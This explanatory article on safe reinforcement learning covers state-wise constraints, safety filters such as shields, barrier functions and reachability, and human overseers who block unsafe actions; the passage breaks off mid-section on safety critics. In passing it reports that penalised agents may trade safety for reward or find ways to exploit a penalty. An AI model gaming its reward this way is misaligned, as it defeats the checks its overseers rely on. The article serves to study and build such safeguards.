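# Safe reinforcement learning with state-wise constraints and human feedback

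## What does it mean to constrain an agent state by state?

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a program that steers a car, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds safety requirements that the agent must meet as it learns and acts. Most work in the field limits the total harm or risk over a run, averaged over many runs, whereas a state-wise constraint applies at every step. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that holds a glass and may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. Letting go too early even once breaks the glass, however carefully the robot moved before. People are involved because someone has to decide what counts as unsafe, and because a person watching the agent can sometimes stop it before it does damage.

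### A car in slow traffic

Take a car in slow traffic whose controller picks an action once a second. The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the car's speed, its lane, the gap to the vehicle ahead), a set of actions (brake, accelerate, steer), a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), here the metres travelled in that second, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the car got there. The policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and it may choose at random with set probabilities. One run from start to finish is an episode. The ordinary goal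 is to find the policy with the highest return, the expected sum of discounted rewards:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where E is the average over everything random in the traffic and in the policy.

Nothing in that goal keeps the car from tailgating. A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the gap gets too small, but agents penalised for violations may still trade safety for a higher reward, as Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*. They add that no saving in travel time justifies driving dangerously near a pedestrian. Researchers therefore use a cost function, c, separate from the reward, to measure how unsafe each step is. For driving, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes a minimum distance that the car must keep at all times. If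 that minimum is 5 metres, the cost of a step can be the number of metres by which the gap falls short, so it is 0 at 5 metres or more, 1 at 4 metres and 4 at 1 metre.

### A limit on the total and a limit on each step

A constrained Markov decision process, the framework that Eitan Altman set out in 1999, adds to the search for a high return the condition that the expected total cost stay within a budget d:

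E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

This is a cumulative constraint. The state-wise version drops the sum. In the definition that Zhao and colleagues use in their survey, every transition from one state to the next must satisfy

c(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ≤ w

and any step that exceeds w is a violation. The difference shows up as soon as one puts in numbers. Let an episode last 100 steps, without discounting, and set d = 5 and w = 0.1.

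| Policy | Cost of the steps | Total | Total at most 5? | Every step at most 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 on each step | 4 | yes | yes |
| B | 4 on one step, 0 on the other 99 | 4 | yes | no |
| C | 0.1 on each step | 10 | no | yes |

Under policy A, the car drives 4 centimetres too close to the one ahead for all 100 seconds, which is too small an error to notice. Under policy B, it keeps a perfect distance for 99 seconds and spends the remaining second one metre from the bumper ahead. The violations add up to 4 in both cases, so a budget d on the total either allows both policies or rules out both. Discounting can make this worse, because with γ = 0.99 a lapse of 4 on the last step adds only about 1.5 to the total.

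Policy C shows that the state-wise limit is not always stricter, because it never violates w but still exceeds d. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the algorithm SCPO, derives the budget at which the state-wise limit does become strictly stronger. That budget d equals w times the (discounted) number of steps, here 0.1 × 100 = 10. Every policy that satisfies w then also satisfies d, but some policies, such as B, satisfy d and violate w.

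A budget for the total, unlike a fixed limit on each step, lets the agent save up what it doesn't use. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint and prove that a limit on the total can always be restated as a limit on each step, provided the limit at each step is whatever remains of the budget. Policy B has 5 units left when it closes up on the car in front, so it may use 4 of them at once. This is reasonable for fuel, wear or the average rate of minor lapses, but for collisions it means that a long stretch of careful driving permits one dangerous second.

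Most research has nevertheless used the cumulative form because, as Wachi and colleagues explain, an expected total of costs has the same mathematical structure as an expected total of rewards. An algorithm can therefore multiply the cost by a weight λ, subtract the result from the reward, and train as usual. Lagrangian methods do this, raising λ while the policy exceeds its cost limit and lowering λ while the policy is below it. In April 2026, Kushwaha and colleagues still used the expected total as their default, and noted that practitioners often enforce per-step limits outside the learning algorithm.

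Per-step limits are difficult to enforce partly because an agent can satisfy them now and still be unable to avoid violating them later. For example, a car approaching a stationary lorry too fast may already be unable to avoid a collision, even though it has not yet violated any constraint. Methods therefore have to account for the safe set (the states from which some policy can avoid violations forever), often by using a safety filter that checks each proposed action before execution.

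### On every transition, with high probability, or on average

Traffic is random, so the same policy can produce different episodes, and "every step" can mean at least three things. Under the survey definition above, which is the strictest, no transition that the policy can produce may exceed w. A weaker definition permits exceptions with a small, stated probability. The weakest applies the limit to an average. The SCPO paper uses this last definition, although its title and its name for the problem use the same terms as the strict version.

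A limit on the average can still allow crashes. Suppose we use a simpler cost, 1 for a crash and 0 for everything else, and set w to 0.1. If a policy crashes in one episode out of twenty, the highest cost of any step is 1 in that episode and 0 in the other nineteen. The average is 0.05, so the policy satisfies the constraint, and it would do so with up to one crash in every ten episodes.

That calculation uses the expected maximum cost per episode. Zhao and colleagues constrain this quantity in practice because solving for a separate constraint on each transition takes a great deal of computation as episodes grow longer. Their initial definition bounds the expected cost of each transition separately and, taken literally, is even looser. A policy could crash in every episode and still satisfy it if the crash were equally likely to happen at each of the 100 steps, because the expected cost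 at each step would be 0.01.

The high-probability version closes much of this gap. It requires that the worst cost of an episode stay below the limit with probability at least p. The policy with one crash in twenty just meets p = 0.95 and fails p = 0.99. Since the true distribution of costs is unknown, Zhao and colleagues in 2024 bounded it from two quantities that an algorithm can estimate, requiring

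mean + k × variance ≤ w

for the worst cost per episode. The confidence is then at least 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1), where ψ is the smallest variance that occurs. In the crash example the mean is 0.05 and the variance 0.0475. If that is also the smallest variance, a confidence of 95 percent takes k = 20, and the left-hand side comes to 1.0, ten times the limit. So this test rejects a policy that the bare 95 percent requirement would let through. The caution is the price of a bound that has to hold for any distribution with the same mean and variance.

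Weaker versions of the constraint are used because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, the cost of a step in a random environment may have no upper bound, and then no policy can satisfy the limit with certainty. The strict form suits systems whose behaviour is deterministic or whose disturbances have known bounds. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, assume deterministic dynamics and require the constraint to hold at every step from almost every starting state. They note that the constraint is hard "at the level of the formulation". It defines which policies are acceptable, but their algorithm learns its estimates of danger from data, so testing is still needed to establish whether the trained policy is safe.

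### A budget of zero

If costs are never negative, setting the budget d to zero forbids every costly step, so a constraint on the total cost is equivalent to a constraint on each step. This is because a sum of non-negative costs is zero only if each cost is zero, and the average of such sums over episodes is zero only if the sum is zero in all episodes except a set of probability zero. He, Zhao and Liu (2023) state this equivalence in *AutoCost*. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) uses it to distinguish hard constraints, which have a budget of zero, from soft ones, which have a budget above zero and which the agent may breach now and then. The per-step limit w can also be nonzero if the cost is replaced by its excess over w, max(c − w, 0), or, as in *FISAR* (2020), by a binary cost summed without discounting over a finite episode.

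In experiments, existing algorithms for cumulative constraints failed to enforce state-wise ones when their cost limit was simply set to zero. He and colleagues trained two standard methods, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals while avoiding hazards. Both methods brought the average cost per episode down to 0.5 when that was the limit, but neither reached zero violations with a limit of 0, even after its policy had stopped improving. The costs oscillated around the limit, and since a cost cannot be negative, oscillation around zero means violations. They then tried limits below zero, which no policy can meet. At −1.0, CPO stopped violating the constraints but lost much of its reward, while PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as before.

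Anwar and colleagues used a neural network as their cost function, and its output is always slightly above zero. A budget of exactly zero would have ruled out every policy, so they set a very small positive one. Most other work also uses positive budgets, but *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) objects that these allow some average cost and so do not fit a hard state-wise problem.

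### Safe while learning, or only afterwards

The discussion so far concerns a single policy, but learning produces a series of policies, π₁, π₂, ..., πₙ, and each one drives the car for a while. Safety after convergence requires only the final policy, πₙ, to satisfy the constraint, while safety during training requires every policy in the series to satisfy it. Zhao and colleagues organise their survey around this distinction, which is independent of the three strengths of constraint above. A method may aim for a final policy that satisfies a very strict constraint and still crash the car thousands of times during training.

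That may be acceptable in a simulator. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) reports no unsafe states during training for methods that learn entirely inside a learned simulator. In the same study, a conventional algorithm, DrQ-v2, learned to drive in the real task environment and spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, since DrQ-v2 trained for reward alone and was not told to avoid grass, but it gives a sense of how much unsafe behaviour ordinary trial and error can involve. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, point out that accurate simulators are rare for robots and road traffic. Without one, some of the learning has to happen on the real system.

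During training, a model-free learner improves its policy directly from experience, without a model of how its actions change the world. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) explain in *Trial without Error* that, without prior knowledge, such an agent avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and suffered the result. Suppose two roads have looked identical in everything a car has experienced so far, but a certain manoeuvre is harmless on one and causes a crash on the other. The car's data cannot distinguish the roads, so a learner that ever tries the manoeuvre will crash on one of them. Nor can the learner avoid all new actions, because every action is new at the start and it would learn nothing. Zhao and colleagues therefore call it impossible to guarantee hard state-wise safety during training without prior knowledge of the dynamics.

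The prior knowledge can be incomplete. Yang and colleagues start from a rough model that lists the possible next states for each state and action, and the list only has to include the true next state. Their algorithm explores only where every listed outcome is safe, and it had no violations on classic control tasks. Another form of prior knowledge is a policy that is already safe, even if it earns little reward. According to *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), an agent that knows such a policy can learn with zero constraint violation with high probability, while an agent that knows only that one exists can keep the violation bounded. *DOPE* (2021) and *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) also assume a known safe policy in order to avoid violations during learning. These theoretical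 works constrain an expected total, so "zero violation" means that no policy used in learning goes over budget on average, though individual steps may still be unsafe.

Without such a starting point, the realistic aim is to reduce accidents. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a safety filter alongside the policy, using a learned model that estimates its own uncertainty. In simulations of a pole-balancing cart and a walking robot, this method cut failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with established methods. That is an excellent result for a simulated walker, but whether the same reduction would make a car safe enough depends on how many failures there were to begin with.

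### What people contribute

A human can supply the missing knowledge in two different roles. One is to define the constraint. The formulas above take the cost function as given, but few people could write one that captures everything a careful driver avoids. An evaluator can instead label recorded steps or episodes as safe or unsafe, or compare two of them. In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), people see a pair of trajectories and indicate which is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmless. Demonstrations convey the constraint less directly. Anwar and colleagues illustrate them with a cartoon in which an expert takes the longer of two bridges to a goal because the shorter one has a lion on it. The shorter bridge would earn more reward, so an agent that watches the expert avoid it can infer that something is wrong with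 it.

The other role is to enforce the constraint while the agent is running. Saunders and colleagues put a person between the agent and its environment, who checks each proposed action before it takes effect and replaces catastrophic actions with safe ones. In a takeover, the human controls the system for a while, as a safety driver does when taking the wheel. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that such methods generally leave the operator to monitor the system, decide when to intervene and produce the correction. It gives those tasks to a learned component and keeps human takeover as a fallback.

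An evaluator can replay a recording and take time to judge it, and a mistake corrupts the definition without causing an immediate accident. An enforcer has to be present and act in time. In practice, one person often does both. For example, Saunders and colleagues leave the definition of "catastrophic" to the overseer. Each block therefore stops an action and adds a labelled example of what the overseer will not accept.

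## How are unsafe actions stopped when the system's dynamics are known?

A car travelling at 20 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by at most 8 m/s², needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If it is 10 metres from a wall, it will hit the wall at about 15 m/s whatever its controller does, yet a check of its present state finds no violation because it has not touched anything. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

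A safety filter therefore has to check whether an action keeps the system inside the safe set. For this car, the safe set consists of every distance d and speed v with d ≥ v²/16. If the car instead starts 30 metres from the wall, still at 20 m/s, it is inside the set with 5 metres to spare. If the policy proposes holding that speed for one second, the car won't hit the wall during that second, but it will end up in the hopeless state described above, so the filter must block the action. Full braking for the same second keeps the car in the safe set, because it leaves the car 14 metres from the wall at 12 m/s, and the car then needs only 9 metres to stop.

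If the system starts in the safe set, the filter always has a safe action available, because every state in the set has at least one action that leads to another state in the set. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) proves this by induction for methods that give hard guarantees during and after training. For most systems, nobody can write down the exact safe set, so the filter uses a smaller set that it can verify. It may then reject some safe actions, but it never accepts an unsafe one.

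### Masking, replacement and projection

At 30 metres and 20 m/s, the car stays in the safe set if it brakes at 5.7 m/s² or more during the next second. If the policy prefers to brake at only 2 m/s², that action has to be corrected, and Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to do so.

Masking removes the forbidden actions before the policy chooses, so the car can only pick a value between 5.7 and 8. When there is a short list of actions, the filter sets the probability of each forbidden one to zero and scales up the rest to sum to one. Replacement lets the policy choose freely and swaps a forbidden choice for an allowed one. The substitute can be a random draw from the allowed range, an action supplied by a human, or the output of a failsafe controller, which here would brake at 8. Projection executes the allowed action closest to the proposal, which here is 5.7.

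These corrections need different amounts of information. Replacement can work with one known safe action per state, but masking requires knowing most of the safe actions, because a policy limited to one or two choices can learn little. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions and an optimisation problem that has a solution at every step.

These methods also change which actions the agent tries during training. Projection moves every unsafe action the agent proposes to the edge of the safe range, so the agent gets disproportionate experience there. A failsafe controller similarly concentrates experience on one action. Random replacement spreads experience evenly over the safe actions, which helps exploration but makes the agent's behaviour more erratic while its proposals are still poor.

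### Shields built from written rules

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes a filter, called a shield, from a specification and an abstraction of the environment. The specification is written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences with terms such as "always" and "in the next step". The abstraction is a coarse model with finitely many states that covers everything the environment might do next.

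The running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Water leaves at up to 1 litre per second and enters at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time.

The algorithm treats control of the tank as a game between the controller and the environment. At each step, the environment makes any move the abstraction allows, and the controller responds with an action. The environment wins if it can ever force a violation. Solving the game gives the discrete safe set, which contains the states from which the controller can prevent a violation forever. The shield permits exactly the actions that keep the system in this set whatever the environment does. For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. From 94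 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second with no outflow would bring the tank to its limit.

Temporal logic can also express rules that depend on past actions as well as the present state. Under the valve rule, whether the controller may close the valve depends on how long it has been open, so the shield tracks recent actions along with the water level.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as the abstraction allows. A shield forbids an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then cause a violation. A less precise abstraction is consistent with more environments, so the shield forbids more actions.

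In a simulated driving task, the shield's only input was which walls lay within 60 pixels of the car. The shield took two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield that determined when a submarine had to surface for oxygen prevented all violations without changing learning performance. Shields are harder to build for larger problems because, according to Krasowski and colleagues, the work grows exponentially with the number of discrete states.

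### Barrier functions

For continuous quantities such as distance and speed, a control barrier function gives a rule that a computer can check at each step. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside. The filter permits an action only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × h(present state)

where η is a number between 0 and 1. Take h to be the distance to a wall and η = 0.2, so that h may shrink by at most 20 percent per step. From 10 metres the vehicle may advance 2 metres, then 1.6, then 1.28. After n steps it still has 10 × 0.8ⁿ metres left, so it approaches the wall ever more slowly and never reaches it.

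This simple rule ignores speed and braking. It would suit a slow robot that can stop at once, but not the car at 10 metres and 20 m/s, which would travel 16 metres in the next second even under full braking. Distance is not a valid barrier function for this car, because h is positive even in this state, where a crash is unavoidable. A better choice is the distance left over after an emergency stop, h = d − v²/16. At 30 metres and 20 m/s, this h equals 5 and may fall to 4 within the next second, which requires braking at about 7.5 m/s². Staying in the safe set would require only 5.7 m/s². The barrier rule thus excludes some safe actions so that the car approaches the edge of the safe set gradually.

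*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) combines such a rule with standard learning algorithms. At each step, a filter finds the smallest correction that makes the proposed action satisfy the rule. It does this by solving a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers handle quickly. To keep the problem in this form, the paper uses functions h that are linear in the state and dynamics in which the action has a linear effect on the next state.

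The filter starts from a rough model of the dynamics. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an estimate with an error margin, is then used to estimate how the real dynamics differ from the model. The filter assumes the pessimistic end of that margin, for example two standard deviations from the estimate for 95 percent confidence. Safety is therefore guaranteed with high probability rather than with certainty, and the filter becomes less cautious as it gets more data.

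Sometimes no available action satisfies the rule, for instance because the motor is too weak. The program therefore includes a slack variable ε, which relaxes the rule but carries a penalty weight of around 10¹². If the slack never exceeds ε, h cannot fall below −ε/η. With η = 0.2, a slack of 10 centimetres allows an overshoot of up to half a metre.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within one radian of upright, using a model whose mass and length were both 40 percent too high. The pendulum never left the safe region during training. At first the filter held it near the edge of that region, because the untrained policy kept proposing bad actions, but by the end the filter had stopped intervening. In a second simulation, the agent drove the fourth of five cars in a line and had to keep a gap of 2 metres. The agent never violated this constraint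 with the filter, while almost all trials without it had collisions, even late in training.

### A game against the worst disturbance

Cheng and colleagues assume that someone supplies a valid h, whereas Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safe set by solving a game in continuous time. Each trajectory's score is its smallest safety margin, such as its shortest distance to the wall. The controller tries to maximize this score, while an imaginary opponent tries to minimize it by varying wind, friction and modelling errors within a fixed bound. The safe set consists of the states from which the controller can keep the score at zero or above under every permitted disturbance.

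If a wet road means the brakes may slow the car at anywhere from 6 to 8 m/s², the opponent always picks 6, the worst case. The stopping distance from 20 m/s then rises from 25 to 33 metres, so a car with only 30 metres to stop is no longer in the safe set.

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, let the learning algorithm act freely inside the safe set and impose the computed safe action at its boundary. A loose bound on the disturbance shrinks the safe set and leaves the agent little room to learn, while a bound that is too tight invalidates the guarantee. Fisac and colleagues therefore estimate the disturbance from flight data with a Gaussian process. Their filter also intervenes when new observations cast doubt on the model, even if the vehicle is well inside the safe set.

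The researchers tested this on a real quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, which learned to follow a vertical path close to the ground. The quadrotor never crashed during training, even though the safety analysis treated it as a simple point mass. When they switched on a fan, which the model did not account for, the quadrotor retreated from the affected region. Without the online check of the model, the same disturbance could drive it into the ground.

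The drawback is the amount of computation. Standard methods evaluate the game on a grid, and with 100 points per state variable, four variables need 100 million points and ten need 10²⁰. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at about four variables. Fisac and colleagues point to methods that can split some, but not all, larger systems into nearly independent parts.

### What each guarantee depends on

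| Filter | Assumption | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | The abstraction covers everything the environment can do | An event outside the abstraction, or a hazard missing from the specification |
| Barrier function with quadratic program | A valid h, dynamics of the right form, error margins that contain the true error | A step that needs slack, or a model error beyond the margin |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | The disturbance stays within its bound | A stronger disturbance, such as an unexpected gust |

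The model of the dynamics can be approximate. Krasowski and colleagues require only that it include every behaviour of the real system that matters for safety, so a crude model with wide error bounds is acceptable, though it permits fewer actions. If the real system does something that the model excludes, the guarantee no longer applies. Alshiekh and colleagues include this limit in their game by counting any environment behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the controller, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction.

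The barrier method's safety proof covers training, but only if the dynamics are known and the Gaussian process's error margins are accurate from the first step, when the process has the least data. Cheng and colleagues present the method as safe throughout training, with high probability. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues stress its reliance on both conditions and list it among methods that are safe only after convergence.

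All three filters also require an accurate estimate of the current state. If a position estimate is 0.2 seconds old, a car travelling at 20 m/s is 4 metres closer to the wall than estimated, which is most of its 5-metre margin in the earlier example. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends recent state estimates with justified error bounds, corrections that the hardware can carry out in time, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. Krasowski and colleagues add that perception must also be verified for the whole system to be provably safe.

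No safety filter can prevent a collision if another driver is determined to cause one. Researchers therefore often weaken the specification to "legal safety", under which violations that other road users make inevitable do not count against the agent.

### Which correction works best?

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three corrections on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. All the filters used the same precomputed safe set, and each combination of filter and learning algorithm ran with ten random seeds. No filtered agent committed a violation. On the quadrotor, three of the standard algorithms (PPO with continuous actions, TD3 and SAC) had violation rates of 0.94 to 0.96 when trained and run without a filter.

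The next table gives the average reward of the trained quadrotor policies, where values closer to zero are better. The percentages are the share of steps on which the filter changed the action, except for masking, where the study used a different measure. Replacement here means substituting a random safe action.

| Learning algorithm | Masking | Replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.43 | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) |
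| PPO, discrete actions | −0.25 | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) |
| TD3 | −0.16 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) |
| DQN | −0.15 | −0.05 (0%) | −0.09 (12%) |

Krasowski and colleagues conclude that replacement performed best on average. Its mean score in the table is −0.19, compared with −0.25 for each of the other methods. But it scored highest for only two of the four algorithms, and the spread between episodes was often as large as the gap between methods. For PPO with discrete actions, for example, replacement scored −0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.16. The same algorithm scored −0.11 without a filter, and its finished policy had no violations either, so a filter does not always improve the final result.

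The more consistent finding is that projection intervened more often than replacement. With SAC, projection changed 52 percent of actions, while random replacement changed 5 percent. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this happens because projection leaves the system at the edge of what is allowed, so the next state has few safe actions, and after a few bad proposals in a row hardly any are left. Small rounding errors can then make the optimisation unsolvable. They advise against projection unless a barrier function or a similar formulation already exists.

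Masking did well when the agent had a short list of actions, but the paper's version for continuous actions requires the safe actions to form a box centred in the full range. The braking car fails this requirement because its safe actions all lie at the hard-braking end.

The ranking may not hold for larger problems. The pendulum has two state variables and the quadrotor six, and both tasks involve staying near a fixed point. The ranking also varied across the driving studies that Krasowski and colleagues reviewed. Brosowsky and colleagues found that agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection, while Wang found that agents reached the goal less often with masking, possibly because the masked agent had only three actions.

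### What the learner should be told

Suppose the policy proposes braking at 2 m/s² and the filter changes this to 8 m/s². The learning algorithm must then store the resulting slowdown and reward under one of the two actions. If it stores the proposed action, the data show gentle braking slowing the car sharply, which is wrong for the car alone but correct for the car and filter together. If it stores the executed action, the data describe the car's physics correctly, but the policy did not choose that action.

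The difference matters most for on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which assume that their training data come from the current policy. Off-policy algorithms such as TD3 can also learn from actions that the current policy did not choose. A third option is to store the proposed action and subtract a penalty from the reward, so that the policy learns to avoid proposing actions that the filter would change. Krasowski and colleagues tested these options with random replacement on the quadrotor. The rewards below do not include the penalty.

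| Stored experience | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed action | −0.43 (86%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.18 (7%) |
| Proposed action | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) |
| Proposed action, with penalty | −0.28 (10%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.21 (13%) |

Storing the executed action with PPO produced a policy that depended on the filter in more than 80% of steps. The choice made little difference with TD3. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible and storing the executed action only with off-policy algorithms. They warn that the penalty may need careful tuning on other tasks, or that the agent may find ways to exploit it.

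Alshiekh and colleagues found a case in which penalizing the agent for each corrected action led to worse results. In one of their grid worlds, a robot had to visit two regions without hitting the walls or another moving robot. The agent could submit up to three actions in order of preference, and the shield executed the first safe one. Only the agent that submitted three actions and received no penalty found the best path. Agents that received penalties, or that submitted one action at a time, learned worse routes. Penalties can discourage the agent from going near the edge of the safe set, even when the best route runs along it.

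Cheng and colleagues argue for learning from the executed action, and they did so successfully with TRPO, an on-policy algorithm. They also changed the policy, so their success does not necessarily contradict the PPO result. Their controller adds the filter's earlier corrections to the network's output, so the next update starts from what the system actually did. Storing every past correction would be impractical, so a second neural network approximates their sum. This approximation loses a theoretical guarantee on reward but keeps the safety guarantee, because the quadratic program still checks the final action.

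The filter usually has to stay in place after training, whichever experience the algorithm stores. Alshiekh and colleagues explain that without a penalty for unsafe proposals, an optimal policy can still make them, because the filter always replaces them with safe actions. Even a penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy will have stopped making them.

Filtering can also keep the agent from finding the best policy. The usual convergence proofs require the agent to try every action in every state repeatedly, which a filter can prevent. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, shows that some restrictions avoid this problem because they depend on how the agent reached a state. A robot that may not turn right twice in a row can still try a right turn everywhere, as long as it sometimes arrives by another route. But if it may turn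 right only after moving up twice, it can never do so in the two lowest rows of the grid. Chen derives an exact condition for when the agent can still attain the unrestricted optimum, but checking it requires a known, deterministic environment.

The best policy without safety restrictions is often the wrong target, because the fastest policy may hit pedestrians. Alshiekh and colleagues show that standard algorithms still converge to the best policy for the shielded system, provided that the learner can observe the shield's internal state and the shield chooses replacement actions by a fixed rule. The real loss comes from safe actions that the filter forbids because its model is too cautious. But a filter can also speed up learning by leaving fewer actions to explore. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, filtered agents learned about as fast as unfiltered ones or faster.

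### Filters that need less prior work or a less exact model

Some recent filters avoid computing the safe set in advance. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026), the filter simulates what would happen if a backup policy took over. For the car, the backup policy would be full braking, and a state would count as safe if the simulated car stopped before the wall. In general, the backup policy must bring the system into a small region within a fixed time and without violating any constraints, and a simple controller must provably keep it there.

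Yun and colleagues train the backup policy by reinforcement learning to recover from as many states as possible. This policy needs no separate safety proof, because the simulation tests it from each state where the filter relies on it. A poor backup policy shrinks the certified set but does not add unsafe states to it. They then train the main policy with the projection built in as a network layer, so each update accounts for how the filter changes the proposed actions. In simulation, a quadrotor learned a looping manoeuvre with no safety failures and outperformed all the comparison methods. The quadrotor has ten state variables, well above the number that Hamilton-Jacobi grids can usually handle. The guarantee still assumes that the dynamics are known and deterministic.

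Several filters now use this idea. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three of them (Backup CBF, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper) by the states in which each leaves the proposed action unchanged.

Other methods require less modeling. Some methods in the survey by Zhao and colleagues need the full equations of motion, but one needs only a simulator it can query. *Safety with Agency* (2025) filters a human racing driver's commands, changing them as little as possible, without explicitly modeling the driver's intent.

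*Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) makes the barrier a function of both the state and the action. An ordinary barrier function applies to the next state, so the filter needs a model to predict that state. A state-action barrier function lets the filter score a proposed action directly. Any guarantee then depends on how accurately the algorithm has learned the function, including for dangerous actions on which it has little or no data.

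## How can an agent respect state-wise constraints when danger has to be learned?

A data centre operator may have years of temperature logs but no equations that predict how a change in pump speed will affect each room. An agent controlling the cooling then has to learn from data which actions are dangerous. It can use this knowledge in a safety filter, like those in the previous section, or in the policy itself. Either way, safety depends on a learned estimate, which is least reliable in dangerous situations that the data rarely contain.

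### A one-step safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, train a filter on logs of this kind. A small neural network takes the state s and outputs a vector g(s), which gives the sensitivity of the cost to each component of the action. The filter then predicts

next cost ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a

where c(s) is the present cost, such as a temperature, and the dot means multiplying matching components and adding the results. The sensitivities can vary with the state in complicated ways, but the prediction is linear in the action. The filter can therefore find the closest allowed action with a formula, without running an optimisation program. For a limit w, it computes

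λ = max(0, [c(s) + g(s)·a − w] / [g(s)·g(s)])

and executes a − λg(s).

Suppose the current cost is 0.7, the limit is 0.9, the sensitivity is (0.5, 0) and the policy outputs the action (1, 0.2). The predicted cost is 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0.2 = 1.2, which is 0.3 over the limit. Dividing 0.3 by 0.5² gives λ = 1.2, so the filter subtracts 1.2 × (0.5, 0) = (0.6, 0). The corrected action is (0.4, 0.2), with a predicted cost of 0.9. The second component stays the same because it has no effect on the cost.

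The formula assumes at most one constraint matters at a time. If there are several constraints, the filter computes a λ for each and corrects only for the one with the largest λ, so a robot in a corner might move away from one wall and still end up too close to the other. Dalal and colleagues suggest treating the distance to the nearer wall as a single signal, but leave jointly modelling more than a few signals to future work.

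They tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, a ball follows a moving target along a line or inside a cube, and in the other two, a spaceship has to reach a target without touching the walls. For each task, they trained the sensitivity network on 1,000 episodes of random actions, then trained a policy with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. With the safety layer, they counted no violations in any of the ten runs per task. When they penalised the agent for going near a boundary instead of using the layer, violations occurred at all six penalty margins they tried. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned a good policy.

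The count of zero violations comes from separate evaluation episodes, one after each training episode, and excludes the random-action phase, in which an episode ended whenever the object crossed its boundary. Dalal and colleagues argue that operators of real plants can collect random-action data safely by setting a cautious limit and switching to a backup controller whenever the system reaches it.

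They also found that the filter's accuracy on logged data did not reliably predict its performance. Logs in which each episode repeated a single random action led to more accurate predictions but a worse filter than logs with a new random action at every step.

A more basic limitation is that the layer predicts only one step ahead. That is enough for the ball, which can change its velocity at once. The spaceship has inertia, so Dalal and colleagues started corrections 0.05 from the wall, in a corridor of width 1. The car from the previous section needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A fixed margin would have to be at least that large and would still apply at walking pace.

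### Critics that estimate long-run risk

A safety critic looks further ahead. It is a learned function Q(s, a) that estimates the risk of a violation at any later time if the agent takes action a now and then continues with its current policy. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train theirs to satisfy

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × (average Q of the next state and action)

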